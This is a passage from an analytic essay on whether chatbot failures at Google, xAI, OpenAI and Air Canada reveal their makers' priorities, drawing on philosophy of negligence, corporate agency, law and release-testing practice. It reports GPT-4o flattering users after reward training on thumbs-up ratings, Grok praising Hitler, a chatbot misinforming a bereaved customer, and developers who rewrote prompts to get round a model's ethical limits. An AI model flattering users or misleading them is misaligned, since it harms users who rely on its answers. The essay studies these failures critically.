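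Grok 4's searches are weak evidence even of what xAI was aiming for. The model searched for Musk's views, but his ownership of xAI explains that whether or not the company wanted it to. xAI's written instructions and Musk's own posts are the clearest evidence of the politics the company wanted, and the searches add little to them.

### What an ordinary test would have found

The statistician Nate Silver, whom Thompson quotes, rejected the idea that this was an accident. He said that Gemini was "behaving exactly as instructed", since requests for Vikings or hockey players are the most ordinary use of such a rule. On this view, a company that chooses a tool also chooses the tool's obvious effects. If the company didn't test the tool first, saying that it intended a smaller correction is a weak defence.

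Philosophers disagree about how closely failing to foresee something resembles choosing it, but the objection also depends on the factual question of how easily the company could have found out.

In *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested how asking for diversity affects the accuracy of historical images. They compiled 756 entries, each naming a historical event, a group who took part in it, and that group's make-up by race or sex according to Wikipedia. They asked the image models DALL·E 3 and Stable Diffusion to draw each group, used software to classify the faces, and compared the results with the record. They then repeated the requests with a short added phrase, such as one asking for people "from diverse racial groups".

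Even without the phrase, DALL·E 3's pictures showed on average about 1.3 more racial groups than the record supported, out of the seven the software could recognise. With the phrase, the excess rose to about two. The share of the seven groups that the pictures correctly showed or left out fell from 65 percent to 57 percent. The phrase probably did more damage than these figures show, because DALL·E 3 may already have been adding "diverse" to some of the requests in the first round.

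Wan and colleagues also found that having a language model first look up who had taken part and add that to the request raised accuracy to 69 percent, slightly higher than with no diversity phrase. They couldn't test Gemini because Google had disabled its ability to generate pictures of people.

Their study of 756 entries came out months after the failure, so Google couldn't have used it. But a tester with a list of a dozen famous groups would have found in an afternoon that a rule for varying people also varies the Founding Fathers. Albergotti found that Adobe's customers had been complaining since May 2023, nine months before Google's failure. One wanted an elderly white man for a comic and kept getting a mixed set.

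Google can fairly say that the general problem is difficult. *Where Fact Ends and Fairness Begins* (2025) calls the question of when a model should put accuracy before diversity unexplored, and offers a checklist that tests the two separately. It argues mathematically that improving one can worsen the other. OpenAI's 2022 limit, which left alone any prompt that specified race or gender, would have protected the prompt for a white veterinarian but not the one for Vikings, since "Viking" specifies neither. Still, the difficulty of borderline cases doesn't excuse a mistake about German soldiers in the 1940s.

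In 2022, Google's researchers warned about social bias in an earlier version of the image model, and WSVN's *Google says its AI image generator would sometimes overcompensate for diversity* reports that such concerns helped persuade the company not to release a public demo. According to a WIRED report that Android Authority summarises, employees who tested the uncensored model before the Gemini launch found that it tended to draw dark-skinned people for the word "rapist". They asked for more time and urged the product team to block all pictures of people.

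So the original skew was well known inside Google, and Google seems to have scrutinized the correction much less than the fault it was meant to fix. If Solana's sources are right, the team knew about the overshoot and launched anyway, and Raghavan's statement that the result was unintended would mean little more than that nobody wanted it. If they are wrong, Google still released the correction, apparently without checking for its most predictable effect.

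Grok's searches were harder to predict, but testing could have found them just as easily. No competitor had published a similar failure, and an engineer reading the prompt would have seen only an instruction to consult all sides. Yet Willison reproduced the behaviour on his first attempt, with a question he calls an "obvious gotcha". A tester would have needed to repeat the question a few times, because the searches didn't always happen, and to read the log as well as the answer, because the one-word answer "Israel" doesn't reveal the search. That is a reasonable amount of testing to expect for a political chatbot whose owner has famous opinions.

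By contrast, no test before July 8 could have found the surname fault that xAI repaired the same week, because the meme behind it came from posts made that day.

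## Whether carelessness shows what a person or a company values

A test with a dozen famous groups would have caught Gemini's historical errors, and Google apparently didn't run one. Critics treat an omission like that as a sign of what the company cared about, while the company treats it as a slip. Philosophers have long disagreed in the same way about whether a person's slips reveal their values. The individual case is simpler because nobody doubts that a person has values.

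### The forgotten birthday

In *Responsibility for Attitudes* (2005), the philosopher Angela Smith describes forgetting a close friend's birthday. She hadn't decided to ignore it or wanted to hurt her friend, but she phoned to apologise when she realised, and in the paper she asks what she was apologising for.

Her answer relies on the idea that people who care about something tend to notice what affects it, as a parent wakes at a child's cough but sleeps through traffic. If Smith judges that her friend matters, she should tend to remember the friend's birthday. Forgetting it is therefore some evidence that she doesn't hold that judgment, or holds it less firmly than she would claim.

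On this account, people are responsible for an attitude when others can reasonably ask them to justify it. Nobody can reasonably ask Smith to justify a headache, because headaches don't depend on what she thinks is worth caring about. But her friend can fairly ask "Don't I matter to you?", even though Smith never chose to forget.

Philosophers call this approach *attributionism*. Levy, who criticizes it in *The Good, the Bad and the Blameworthy*, explains that for an attributionist, a lack of control excuses people only when it means that the act doesn't reflect where they stand on questions of value. Levy sides with the *volitionists*, who hold that people are responsible only for what they have chosen, directly or indirectly.

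The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) groups Smith with writers who tie blame to a person's regard for other people's interests. Unlike Smith, most of them still require the person to know the facts of what she is doing, which rules out blaming somebody who has forgotten a birthday. But according to an announcement of one of her talks at UMBC, a university in Maryland, Smith thinks people are generally less to blame for biases they are unaware of than for explicit ones.

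Smith offers the best philosophical support for the argument from choice, which is weakest where a company never considered a test. If she is right, even an omission that nobody decided on can be evidence of what somebody thought important.

### Why a lapse may show nothing

Gideon Rosen reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. In notes from 1999, *Responsibility and Moral Ignorance*, he imagines Ed, who walks through woods without realising they are private. If Ed carelessly misses clear signs, he is to blame for not knowing, and therefore for trespassing. If he watches for signs and still misses them, he isn't to blame. He could have looked up the property lines at the municipal office, but few walkers do that, and morality requires only ordinary prudence.

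Rosen's 2004 paper, *Skepticism about Moral Responsibility*, turns this kind of case into a general argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. People who do wrong out of ignorance are to blame only if they are to blame for the ignorance.
2. They are to blame for the ignorance only if it resulted from some earlier act or omission for which they are to blame, such as throwing away a manual unread.
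3. They are to blame for that earlier act only if they knew at the time that they shouldn't do it. If they didn't know, the argument returns to step 1.

The chain can end only at a moment when somebody knowingly did what they believed was wrong. Rosen thinks outsiders can rarely establish that such a moment occurred. He claims only that others are rarely entitled to be confident in blaming careless people, not that careless people are innocent.

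Matt King (2009) objects to blaming people for negligence. He argues that people ordinarily think responsibility for a harm requires some conscious control over it, which a negligent person lacks. He also argues that negligence doesn't differ in any relevant way from inadvertence, which people usually excuse. A guest who knocks over a glass hidden behind a newspaper is merely inadvertent, while one who does so after putting it there himself and forgetting seems negligent, though neither had the glass in mind. In *Negligence, Inadvertence, and Moral Responsibility*, Mosqueda (2018) assesses King's argument and agrees that it isn't clear why people treat the two so differently.

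### An engineer who skips a test

Suppose Maya, an engineer at a company with a popular chatbot, rewrites one line of the system prompt to make its answers more direct. The company's rules require her to test the new prompt on 200 political questions first, which takes twenty minutes. Late on a Friday, she puts the new prompt into use without running the test. By Monday, the chatbot has told thousands of people that one party's supporters are gullible.

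Smith would argue that if Maya cared about fairness between parties, it should have occurred to her that a more direct chatbot might insult somebody's politics. Her failure to think of this is some evidence of what she values. Maya might answer that she was exhausted, and Smith can accept that, because she doesn't treat the lapse as conclusive.

Rosen would blame Maya if she remembered the test and skipped it while believing that she shouldn't. If she forgot, he would blame her only if she had knowingly done something wrong earlier that led her to forget, such as switching off the reminder that she knew she needed. King would compare her lapse with a typing error that she failed to spot, which most colleagues would forgive.

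Most philosophers reject Rosen's standard because it would excuse most people who do wrong without realising it, but they disagree about what is wrong with it. Some of the replies surveyed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy require less knowledge than Rosen does. Alexander Guerrero argues that people who suspect an act may be wrong can be to blame for going ahead. Dana Nelkin and Samuel Rickless argue that people who know they are running a risk of forgetting can be to blame for what they later forget. By these standards, Maya could be to blame without believing she was doing wrong, if she knew that small edits sometimes have large effects or that she tends to forget tests on Fridays.

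William FitzPatrick doesn't require knowledge at the earlier stage. He imagines Mr. Potter, a ruthless businessman who sincerely thinks his methods are acceptable. FitzPatrick blames Potter if he had a fair chance to learn better and missed it through arrogance, laziness or lack of curiosity. Levy replies that Potter doesn't regard these as faults, so he sees no reason to correct them, and others can't reasonably expect him to. Maya would be in Potter's position if she sincerely believed that only cranks complain about bias and so never looked into a complaint.

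Other philosophers blame people for failing to notice what they could and should have noticed, whatever their attitude. George Sher's example is Alessandra, who leaves the family dog in a hot car while she collects her children from school. A long dispute at the school distracts her, and she returns to find the dog unconscious. Most people blame her, yet in Sher's telling she cares about the dog, and nothing in her character explains the lapse.

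If Sher is right, people can deserve blame for a lapse that doesn't reveal their values. Some philosophers find that unsatisfactory. Greenberg, in *But What Does that Say About Me?*, objects that theories based only on a person's capacities don't explain why negligence "speaks badly" of anyone, and he adds a separate requirement about the person's regard for others. On either view, though, the fact that Maya could have known isn't enough to show that she didn't care.

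Observers may still infer what someone values from a careless mistake. Levy and Matthew Talbert have suggested that people who see a terrible result assume a lack of concern behind it and blame the person for that assumed attitude. In 2019, however, Samuel Murray and colleagues found in experiments that people's judgments about forgetting depended mainly on whether the person had had a good opportunity to remember. If Levy and Talbert are even partly right, a chatbot failure that millions of people see will make its developer look more callous than an identical failure that nobody shares.

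Maya's other edits are a better guide to her values than the harm she caused. If she skips all kinds of tests when she is tired, Friday's lapse reveals little about her attitude to politics. If she always tests edits that affect payments, however tired she is, and never tests edits that affect political answers, tiredness can't explain the difference. People tend to overlook this kind of evidence. The University of Aberdeen's *Forget about it* describes research in which psychologists gave participants accounts of one person forgetting another. The participants made excuses for the forgetter even when, according to the account, the forgetter had paid attention to other people.

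### Whether a company has values of its own

Even if Maya cared too little about political fairness, we couldn't conclude that her employer did too. We would first need to know what it means for a company to care about something.

Peter French's influential paper *The Corporation as a Moral Person* (1979) argues that every corporation has an *internal decision structure* with two parts. These are a chart of positions, which determines who may decide what, and a set of rules, usually part of company policy, for recognising a decision as the company's own. French imagines three executives voting on whether their oil company will join a uranium cartel. Each may have private reasons for voting yes, such as hope of promotion. But if the vote follows the procedure and fits the company's policy, the company has joined the cartel for its own reasons. On this account, a company can intend something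 that none of its executives personally wants.

Christian List and Philip Pettit reach a similar conclusion in *Group Agency* (2011), but by way of logic. For them a group is an agent if something in it works as beliefs, something works as goals, and the group acts on the two fairly consistently. They then show that a group can't always form its beliefs by counting its members' votes. Suppose three of Maya's managers have to decide whether an edit should wait for testing:

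| | Is this edit risky? | Should risky edits wait? | Should this edit wait? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carl | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each manager is consistent, but the majority's three answers contradict one another. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no voting procedure can guarantee consistent results if it accepts every consistent set of individual opinions, counts all voters equally, and settles each question by the same rule from the votes on that question alone. A company that wants to be consistent therefore has to overrule the majority on at least one question. If it follows the votes on the two general questions, it will delay the edit even though two of the three managers would release it. List and Pettit conclude that the company then has a view of its own.

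The table also shows why critics should be careful about inferring hypocrisy from a company's records. If the company follows the majority on every question, its minutes will record that the edit is risky, that risky edits should wait, and that this one should go out. No manager has been hypocritical, because Ben doesn't think risky edits need to wait and Carl doesn't think this edit is risky, but the combined record looks hypocritical to an outsider.

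Manuel Velasquez rejects the idea that a company has intentions of its own. In *Why Corporations Are Not Morally Responsible for Anything They Do* (1983), he argued that people are responsible for an act only if they form the intention and carry it out through movements of their own bodies. A corporation acts only through employees, who control their own movements. In a later paper he added that talk of a company's intentions is a figurative way of describing a group as if it had a mind. He also worried that anyone satisfied with blaming the company may stop looking for the people who did wrong.

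Velasquez's objection is strong against the claim that a company has aims of its own, apart from those of the people who run it, but weaker against claims about the company's priorities. Whether or not the company has a mind, someone sets the budget and the release date and decides who may merge a prompt edit. Velasquez would insist on finding out who made those decisions. At a company with one dominant owner, his approach differs less from List and Pettit's, because the same person is behind many of the decisions.

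### A written rule and a common habit

Suppose now that Maya's colleagues skip the 200 questions for about half of their small edits, and their managers know it. Her edit broke the company's written policy but followed its usual practice.

On a strict reading of French's 1979 paper, her edit wasn't the company's intentional act, because it didn't fit the policy by which the company recognises its decisions. A company could therefore write an admirable rule, ignore it, and disown the consequences. French later partly addressed this problem with his *principle of responsive adjustment*. If people cause harm unintentionally, learn of it and go on as before, others may hold them responsible for the original harm as though they had intended it. By that principle, if the company kept the habit after Monday, it would become responsible for Friday's edit too.

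List and Pettit can count the habit as the company's from the start, because their account depends on how a group actually works. They compare an organisation to a sealed flask of boiling water that cracks. One molecule breaks the glass by striking its weak point, but the heat made it nearly certain that some molecule would. The company's habit plays the same role as the heat. When engineers skip half of the tests, someone will merge a bad edit sooner or later, and here it was Maya. She is responsible for merging it, but the company is also responsible for making such an act likely.

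Velasquez would judge only individuals, each by what they knew and did. Here that means Maya, the managers who tolerated the habit, and perhaps an executive who set deadlines that left no time for tests.

List and Pettit's account is the most useful for this case because it considers what people do, not only the written policy. But applying it requires evidence of what people do, and outsiders mostly see the policy. When xAI said in May 2025 that someone had got around its review process, it described a rule but didn't say how often its staff followed it.

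Australian criminal law has a test for this problem. Part 2.5 of the Australian Government's *Criminal Code Act 1995* (1995) sets out when a company shares the guilt for an offence that an employee commits. Where the offence requires intention, knowledge or recklessness, prosecutors must show that the company authorised or permitted it, even tacitly. The University of Nottingham's *Criminal responsibility of legal persons* reprints the provisions, which give prosecutors four ways to do so. They can prove that:

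- the board carried out the conduct itself, or authorised or permitted the offence;
- a senior manager did so;
- a *corporate culture* existed that "directed, encouraged, tolerated or led to" the breach;
- the company failed to create and maintain a culture that required people to obey the law.

The Code defines corporate culture as "an attitude, policy, rule, course of conduct or practice" in the company or the relevant part of it. A habit therefore counts as much as a rule does, even if the company has a rule against it. A company can defend itself against the claim about a senior manager by proving that it took proper care to prevent the offence, but the Code offers no such defence to the claims about culture.

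One factor relevant to a company's culture is whether the employee reasonably expected that a senior manager would have authorised the offence. xAI's account of its February 2025 edit left open the possibility that an employee broke a rule to do what he thought his superiors wanted, and this factor addresses that possibility.

For negligence, the Code allows a court to add employees' conduct together, so a company can be negligent even if none of its employees is. Poor supervision can be evidence of negligence, and so can the lack of a system for getting information to the people who need it. If Ana knew that direct prompts produce insults and Ben knew that engineers were skipping the tests, each might have behaved acceptably, but the company could still be at fault because neither had a way to find out what the other knew.

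None of this makes a slanted chatbot answer a crime, since Part 2.5 applies only where somebody has committed an offence. The provisions also don't prove that a lax culture amounts to an intention. A culture can lead to a breach that no one wanted, and the legislators chose to treat the company as guilty in that case too, presumably to stop companies from using good paperwork to avoid liability. The scheme also has critics in Australia, and the Attorney-General's terms of reference for the Australian Law Reform Commission's (2020) review mentioned its complexity. Its most useful lesson for judging a chatbot developer is that an investigator should ask what employees ordinarily did and what they expected their managers to approve, as well as what the rules required.

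### Liability without bad intent

Companies often have to pay for carelessness without anyone asking what they value. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The chatbot linked to a page with the airline's real policy, which didn't allow applications after the trip. Air Canada refused the refund, though one of its representatives admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

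Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), tribunal member Christopher Rivers treated the case as one of *negligent misrepresentation*. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that its statement was wrong or misleading, that it had made the statement negligently, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. None of these elements depends on the airline's intentions. Rivers awarded 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, or 812.02 with interest and fees.

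Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot told customers. Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) describes the ruling slightly differently, saying that Rivers declined to distinguish a chatbot's output from a human representative's statement. Rivers compared it with a web page instead, which makes the chatbot look even less like a separate party that could take the blame.

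Rivers noted that Air Canada had provided no information about the nature of its chatbot, and he decided the case without mentioning a system prompt. *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (2026) observes that the public decision doesn't show the airline producing records of the prompt, the model or the policy text that the chatbot may have drawn on. Rivers found that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care because one part of its website contradicted another and the airline couldn't explain why customers should have trusted one over the other.

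Because the claim was for negligence, a configuration explanation might have helped Air Canada a little if it came with evidence of careful testing and an unforeseeable fault. But merely saying that an outdated setting had caused the error would only have confirmed that the error was on the airline's side. The wrong answer might have come from indifference to grieving customers or from a page that someone forgot to update. Rivers did not need to decide which, so in either case the ruling is not evidence of what Air Canada values.

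*AISPA* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), an audit of the system prompts of 88 commercial products, says a court ruling established that "legal responsibility flows to whoever controls the system prompt". That ruling came from a criminal case in Shanghai. Readers could easily mistake it for *Moffatt*, which the paper discusses shortly before but cites only for the finding about reasonable care.

In that case, two developers built a companion chatbot called AlienChat. The Star's *Jailed Chinese AI chatbot developers appeal in landmark pornography case* (2026) reports that the court sampled 12,495 chats from paying users and found obscene material in 3,618 of them. The court convicted the developers after finding that they had "written and modified system prompts" to get round the model's ethical limits. They appealed. Yicai Global's *China's First AI Pornography Case Is Adjourned at Second-Instance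 Trial* reports that in January 2026 a higher court in Shanghai postponed the hearing until it had expert opinions on the technology.

"Established" is therefore too strong a word for a district court's ruling under appeal. The court also found that the developers had written their prompt for a forbidden purpose, so the case offers little guidance on somebody who controls a prompt and edits it carelessly. Another Chinese court was more lenient where nobody had such a purpose. Sixth Tone reports that it rejected a user's claim for damages over false information from a chatbot, partly because he hadn't shown actual harm and partly because developers have limited control over their models' answers.

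The Shanghai ruling undercuts the idea that a prompt is just a technical detail. The court treated the prompt's text as evidence against the people who wrote it, because it showed what they were trying to do.

### Bugs that belong to nobody

Engineers say, correctly, that all complex software contains errors. In *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), Helen Nissenbaum warned that people go from saying this to treating each error as a kind of natural hazard for which nobody has to answer. This is easier to do because each of the many people who contribute to a system can blame the others, and because people also blame the computer itself.

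One of her cases was the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Software errors contributed, but the makers had also removed hardware safeguards from earlier models and relied on the software instead. Although some software errors were inevitable, the makers decided to leave patients with no protection against them.

The same reasoning applies to prompts. Nobody can predict every effect of an edit, and a company that knows this has a reason to limit how far a bad edit can spread. Nissenbaum was writing about accountability, though, and didn't claim that bugs show their makers' motives. She wanted clear standards of care for software, and wanted producers to compensate people for serious harm even when nobody had been negligent.

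DiResta made a bolder claim in May 2025, days after Grok's remarks about South Africa, when she called AI systems "expressive systems built atop a complex series of choices", including choices about which perspective to centre. She doesn't think anyone can or should remove the makers' values from these systems. She wants companies to disclose them, and proposes public system prompts with a record of every version, notice whenever a company adjusts a model in response to the news or an executive's decision, and audit trails for outputs.

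Her description fits Gemini's pictures well, since Google decided to vary the people in them and says so. It fits an omission such as a missing test less well, because there may have been no choice. Outsiders would learn more from her proposals than from her general claim. A public record of versions can show what changed and when, and a notice that an executive asked for the change would answer most of the question.

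### When carelessness reveals a priority

Smith infers that someone who fails to notice something doesn't care about it, but this inference depends on the lapse having no better explanation. For a company, the main other explanations are that nobody knew of the danger, that preventing it would have cost too much, and that the company is careless about everything. Its carelessness is good evidence of its priorities only if all three are false.

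People with the power to act knew the risk if they had seen a similar failure or received a specific warning, even if they weren't certain it would happen. Companies shouldn't be able to escape blame by avoiding the information. A manager who cancels a test because she fears the result has committed the earlier knowing fault that Rosen requires. A warning that never gets past a junior employee may show that the company communicates badly, and a court could find it negligent for that, but it doesn't show that the directors weighed the risk and thought it unimportant.

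The time and money a precaution takes should be compared with what the company spends on other things of similar size. This is a better measure than whether the company had time before its release date, because the company chose that date. Any business with thousands of users can spare twenty minutes for testing, but a small firm might be unable to pay for six months of outside review.

Selective carelessness reveals the most about what a company values, and people misread it most often. Suppose Maya's company tests every edit that affects payments and hardly any that affect political answers. That shows it gives payments a higher priority, perhaps because payment errors cost it money, but not which party it favours. To show that, the company would have to be more careless about one party than the other, for example if it used the 200 questions to check for insults to one party's supporters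 but not the other's. A company that tests nothing shows only that it puts speed ahead of caution, which is not a political priority.

These conditions are stricter than blame requires. Air Canada lost its case even though nobody had shown that it knew its chatbot was wrong or that it took more care elsewhere. The conditions are also hard for outsiders to check. Journalists can often find out whether a company had been warned, and they can estimate what a test would have cost. But they can't show that the neglect was selective without knowing what the company tests when nothing goes wrong.

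## What testing, review and repair show about priorities

Outsiders rarely learn what a company tests until a public failure, when the company usually says which checks it had and promises new ones. Anyone can then compare those promises with what happens next. xAI made such promises in May 2025, and Grok failed publicly again in July, less than eight weeks later.

### From a draft to the public

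Developers say little about how they release prompts. Neumann and colleagues write that developers rarely report systematic tests of what their prompts do, and seem to write and revise them ad hoc. According to Lin and colleagues, nobody outside the companies reviews prompts systematically either. The usual steps can be inferred from ordinary software practice and from OpenAI's description of how it releases new models. Suppose Maya, the imaginary engineer who skipped a test, now takes her edit through all of these steps.

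She begins by recording who wrote the edit, when and why. This takes about a minute because software for tracking changes does most of it automatically. The record lets the company find and undo a bad edit, though it won't prevent one. A company without such a record probably thinks of the prompt as a bit of text rather than part of the product, perhaps only because the company is new to the business.

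A colleague then reads the edit and approves it. This takes perhaps ten minutes plus some waiting, and software can block the release of any edit that lacks an approval. Review catches employees who act alone and lines that look bad, such as xAI's February instruction to ignore sources critical of Musk. It is much worse at catching lines that look harmless but have strange effects, and a reviewer who shares the author's politics may not notice a slant. Because enforcing review takes so little effort, a company that still doesn't do it after an unapproved edit has caused trouble is probably treating the matter as unimportant.

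The next step is automated testing, in which the developer asks the chatbot the same few hundred questions under the old and new prompts and compares the answers. Running the tests takes little effort, but writing the questions and agreeing on what counts as a slanted answer can take weeks. These tests catch effects on subjects that the edit doesn't mention. The lack of a test for one unusual fault may show nothing about a company's priorities, but a company that tests coding and mathematics thoroughly and asks no political questions gives political fairness a low priority.

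It also matters whether a bad result can stop a release. At OpenAI in April 2025, the tests that could do so mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI also measured how often its models made things up or deceived people, but used those results mainly to track progress.

Maya's company might then give the new prompt to 1 percent of users for a few days. The main drawback is the delay, but a company that skips this step is testing the prompt on all its users at once. A limited release catches faults that depend on real users, including hostile ones, but it can miss rare faults. Suppose the chatbot writes a million replies a day and one in 10,000 is appalling. A full release would produce 100 appalling replies a day. A 1 percent release would produce one, which is far less harmful but also much easier to overlook.

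Someone has to monitor the system after release. Keeping one person on duty around the clock takes more than four full-time employees, since a week has 168 hours. Monitoring is the most expensive routine step, and the only one that can catch a fault that reached users by a path nobody reviewed. Without it, the company learns of its failures from user complaints.

The last step is *rollback*, restoring the previous version, and a company that can't do this has assumed that its releases will work. Rolling back a prompt takes minutes if the company has kept the old text, but switching a product off while staff investigate loses the company users and publicity.

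A failure that reaches the public has usually got past several of these steps, so blaming the prompt explains only where it started. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends investigating AI failures the way aviation investigators study accidents. One system used in aviation sorts causes into four levels: the unsafe act itself, the conditions that made it likely, poor supervision, and the organisation's practices. Changing the prompt belongs to the first level. Investigators need logs and internal documents to examine the other three, and Ezell and colleagues want developers to keep these and hand them over on request.

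### The May promises in July

xAI had promised to publish its prompts, to make sure that no employee could edit them without review, and to have staff watching for bad answers at any hour. heise's *Manipulation of the system prompt* pointed out what was missing: xAI hadn't explained how an unauthorized person came to have such extensive access, or why nobody noticed at first. It was announcing repairs without having published a diagnosis.

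xAI's promise about review was too narrow. By xAI's account, the old instructions came back in July through a change to code that runs before the bot, and no employee had edited the prompt. Neumann and colleagues write that xAI blamed "unauthorized changes" for the July failure as well, but xAI gave that explanation only for the May failure. If xAI's account of July is accurate, the company may have kept its promise as worded. It has never said whether anyone reviewed the code change, or whether a reviewer would have seen that it altered Grok's instructions.

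A different check would have covered both paths. Just before sending text to the model, the software can compare the fixed instructions with the approved version and raise an alarm if they differ. This takes little effort and works however the wrong text got in. xAI had instead strengthened the control that failed in May, as most organisations do after an accident.

xAI reacted slowly for a company that had promised round-the-clock monitoring. The bot ran for some sixteen hours after the faulty update. xAI says it noticed the bad replies in the morning, but it didn't switch the bot off until after 3 PM, at least three hours later. Perhaps the new monitoring team wasn't yet at full strength, or it saw the posts but had no authority to stop the bot. xAI hasn't said. OpenAI took longer to act against its flattering model, which it finished releasing on a Friday and left alone until late on Sunday,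 but flattery is harder to recognise as a fault than praise of Hitler.

Publishing the prompts did not reveal the deprecated lines, because xAI updated the public file by hand. Publication worked better for deliberate changes. It let journalists find the "politically incorrect" line within days, and it let Neumann and colleagues see that on July 15 xAI deleted a line that read "You never parrot the crap from context" and permitted vulgarity. xAI deserves credit for keeping its promise to publish the prompts, which gave its critics much of their best material.

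### Whether xAI kept publishing

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (November 2025) credited xAI with regularly releasing the full prompts for its Grok products. It listed prompts for Grok 3, Grok 4, the bot on X, the feature that explains posts, and the text xAI puts in front of API requests. It found no such openness at Google or Meta.

By then the updates had already become rare. SpaceXAI's GitHub page, in a copy from late October 2025 or after, dates the last change to the prompts to September 2. SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, an entry in a directory of software projects, put the last change six months before a copy from the end of May 2026, or roughly late November 2025. The entry also calls the prompts "actively updated", which was evidently out of date, and a directory is a weaker source than the change history. Still, the two dates are compatible,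 because the GitHub copy could predate the November change.

Willison wrote in 2026 that Anthropic was the only major AI company publishing the prompts of its public chatbots. That contradicts the Future of Life Institute, unless xAI had stopped publishing its prompts in the meantime. Willison knew about xAI's prompt files, since he had criticised the way it updated them in July 2025, but he may have stopped counting them or may not have had xAI in mind.

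xAI hasn't abandoned openness altogether. In 2026 it released the code of Grok Build, its programming tool, including the main system prompt. But Willison notes that it published everything in a single step, so nobody can see how the prompt had changed over time.

The public files may also never have been complete. Apart from the July lines, Grok's web answers on an ethnonationalist claim changed sharply in early November 2025, with no official explanation. Lin and colleagues mention exposed prompts for special Grok personas, including a "crazy conspiracist" who believes that a secret global cabal controls the world. The word "exposed" suggests that readers didn't get them from xAI. A report that Grok 4 Heavy, the $300-a-month version, refused to reveal its prompt is less troubling, because Willison later thought a display fault might be to blame.

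xAI probably published its prompts, with gaps, for about half a year and then stopped, at least until the end of May 2026. It isn't clear whether it has started again. It's hard to believe the prompts didn't change in all that time, since xAI had moved from Grok 4.1 to Grok 4.3 by July. Copying a prompt into a public file takes minutes, and Willison had suggested a way to automate it, so the effort involved can't explain the lapse. xAI seems to have cared less about openness once the scandals had faded, though it was still more open than Google or Meta, which had made no such promise. The lapse is evidence of how much of a priority openness is for xAI, but not of which politics it wants Grok to have.

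### A failure described as a release decision

In the spring of 2025, OpenAI could have offered an explanation like xAI's. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes an OpenAI model designer, Aidan McLaughlin, who said on X that the flattering GPT‑4o had "originally launched with a system message that had unintended behavior effects". This configuration explanation may well be true, though incomplete. OpenAI's fuller account of May 2 mentions the system prompt only as part of the repair and attributes the problem to something else.

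The update combined several changes, including one that rewarded the model during training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. Each change had looked like an improvement by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting flattery. Staff had discussed the risk of flattery in GPT‑4o for some time without adding a release test for it.

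OpenAI overrode the doubts of expert testers who had tried the model in informal sessions that the company calls "vibe checks". Some of these testers were more worried about the model's tone and style than about flattery. The results of the automated tests and the user trial looked good, and OpenAI says it considered whether to hold the model back because of the testers' impressions alone.

Willison had called OpenAI's first explanation "relatively thin", but he compared its later one to a good report on a service outage. The later explanation is also the most damaging that any developer gave in 2025, because in it OpenAI concedes that people with the power to stop the release heard a warning and relied on the favourable numbers instead. xAI has conceded nothing like that about its failures, and it has published far less about who decided what.

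Critics who judge companies only by what the companies admit will be harder on the candid ones. If a company says only that an unnamed person got around a review, outsiders can't tell whether a manager had also heard a warning. They should treat that question as open, since the company knows the answer and has chosen not to give it.

OpenAI promised to let behaviour problems block a launch even when user trials look good. It also said it might let volunteers try some models earlier, and that it would announce even subtle updates. It had not announced the April update because it expected few people to notice. Blocking launches is the promise that requires a real sacrifice, since it commits OpenAI to holding back models that its users like. Delaying a launch over behaviour problems would be the best proof that OpenAI meant it.

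### Why costly repairs count for more than apologies

xAI, Google and OpenAI all expressed regret after these scandals. Their statements may have been sincere, but they do little to show whether a company cares. A developer that is appalled when its chatbot insults one party's supporters will apologise, but so will a developer that worries only about the headlines, because an apology takes little effort and calms customers and advertisers.

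A developer appalled by a failure and one indifferent to it are less likely to act alike when the repair would delay their other work. The appalled developer may postpone its next model by a month to find out what went wrong. The indifferent one would rather not, since the delay lets competitors get ahead and the headlines will fade anyway. A repair is evidence of a developer's priorities to the extent that an indifferent company would have refused to make it.

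Google switched off Gemini's ability to generate pictures of people, and the feature was still off when Wan and colleagues wanted to include it in their study of historical images. Giving up a popular feature while rivals kept theirs shows much more concern than a statement of regret does, but it doesn't show what Google was concerned about. Google may have wanted accurate pictures or feared a second scandal, and either motive would have led it to do the same thing.

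Outside access is harder to fake than extra staff. xAI could announce a monitoring team without showing who was on it or when they worked. Lin and colleagues propose that developers submit their prompts to independent auditors before release, and that the auditors keep the text confidential but publish whether it met a standard. A company that agreed would give up some control and risk a bad verdict. About 40 percent of the 88 products whose prompts Lin and colleagues examined had at least one instruction that worked against users.

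But cost alone doesn't show a company's priorities. A month's delay could ruin a small firm and barely affect a large one, so the cost has to be judged against the company's resources. An expensive repair can also address the wrong fault. If xAI did hire people in May to monitor Grok overnight, it spent a significant amount of money, and Grok still praised Hitler for much of a day.

### Inexperience as a defence

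The developers have a reasonable answer to much of this. Their teams release software every week, and any team working at that pace makes mistakes. Nobody can write a test for every fault in advance, and engineers have only recently learned that one sentence in a prompt can change a chatbot's opinions on subjects the sentence never mentions. OpenAI described a more elaborate process than xAI ever has, and it still released the flattering model.

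xAI can add that it was a much younger company than Google and that its failures took different routes. A company that closes each gap and then falls into the next one may be learning in the ordinary way. Weak controls in a new company are often a sign that nobody there has run such a product before, and they say little about its politics.

Inexperience is a good defence for a first failure, and for faults that were hard to foresee. It is a weaker defence for July, because a company that had suffered two bad prompts in five months had reason to check which text Grok was really receiving. It doesn't excuse the lapse in publication at all, since xAI already knew how to update a public file. An inexperienced company also doesn't have to hurry. If it knows its controls are weak, it can release less, or release to fewer people, until they improve.

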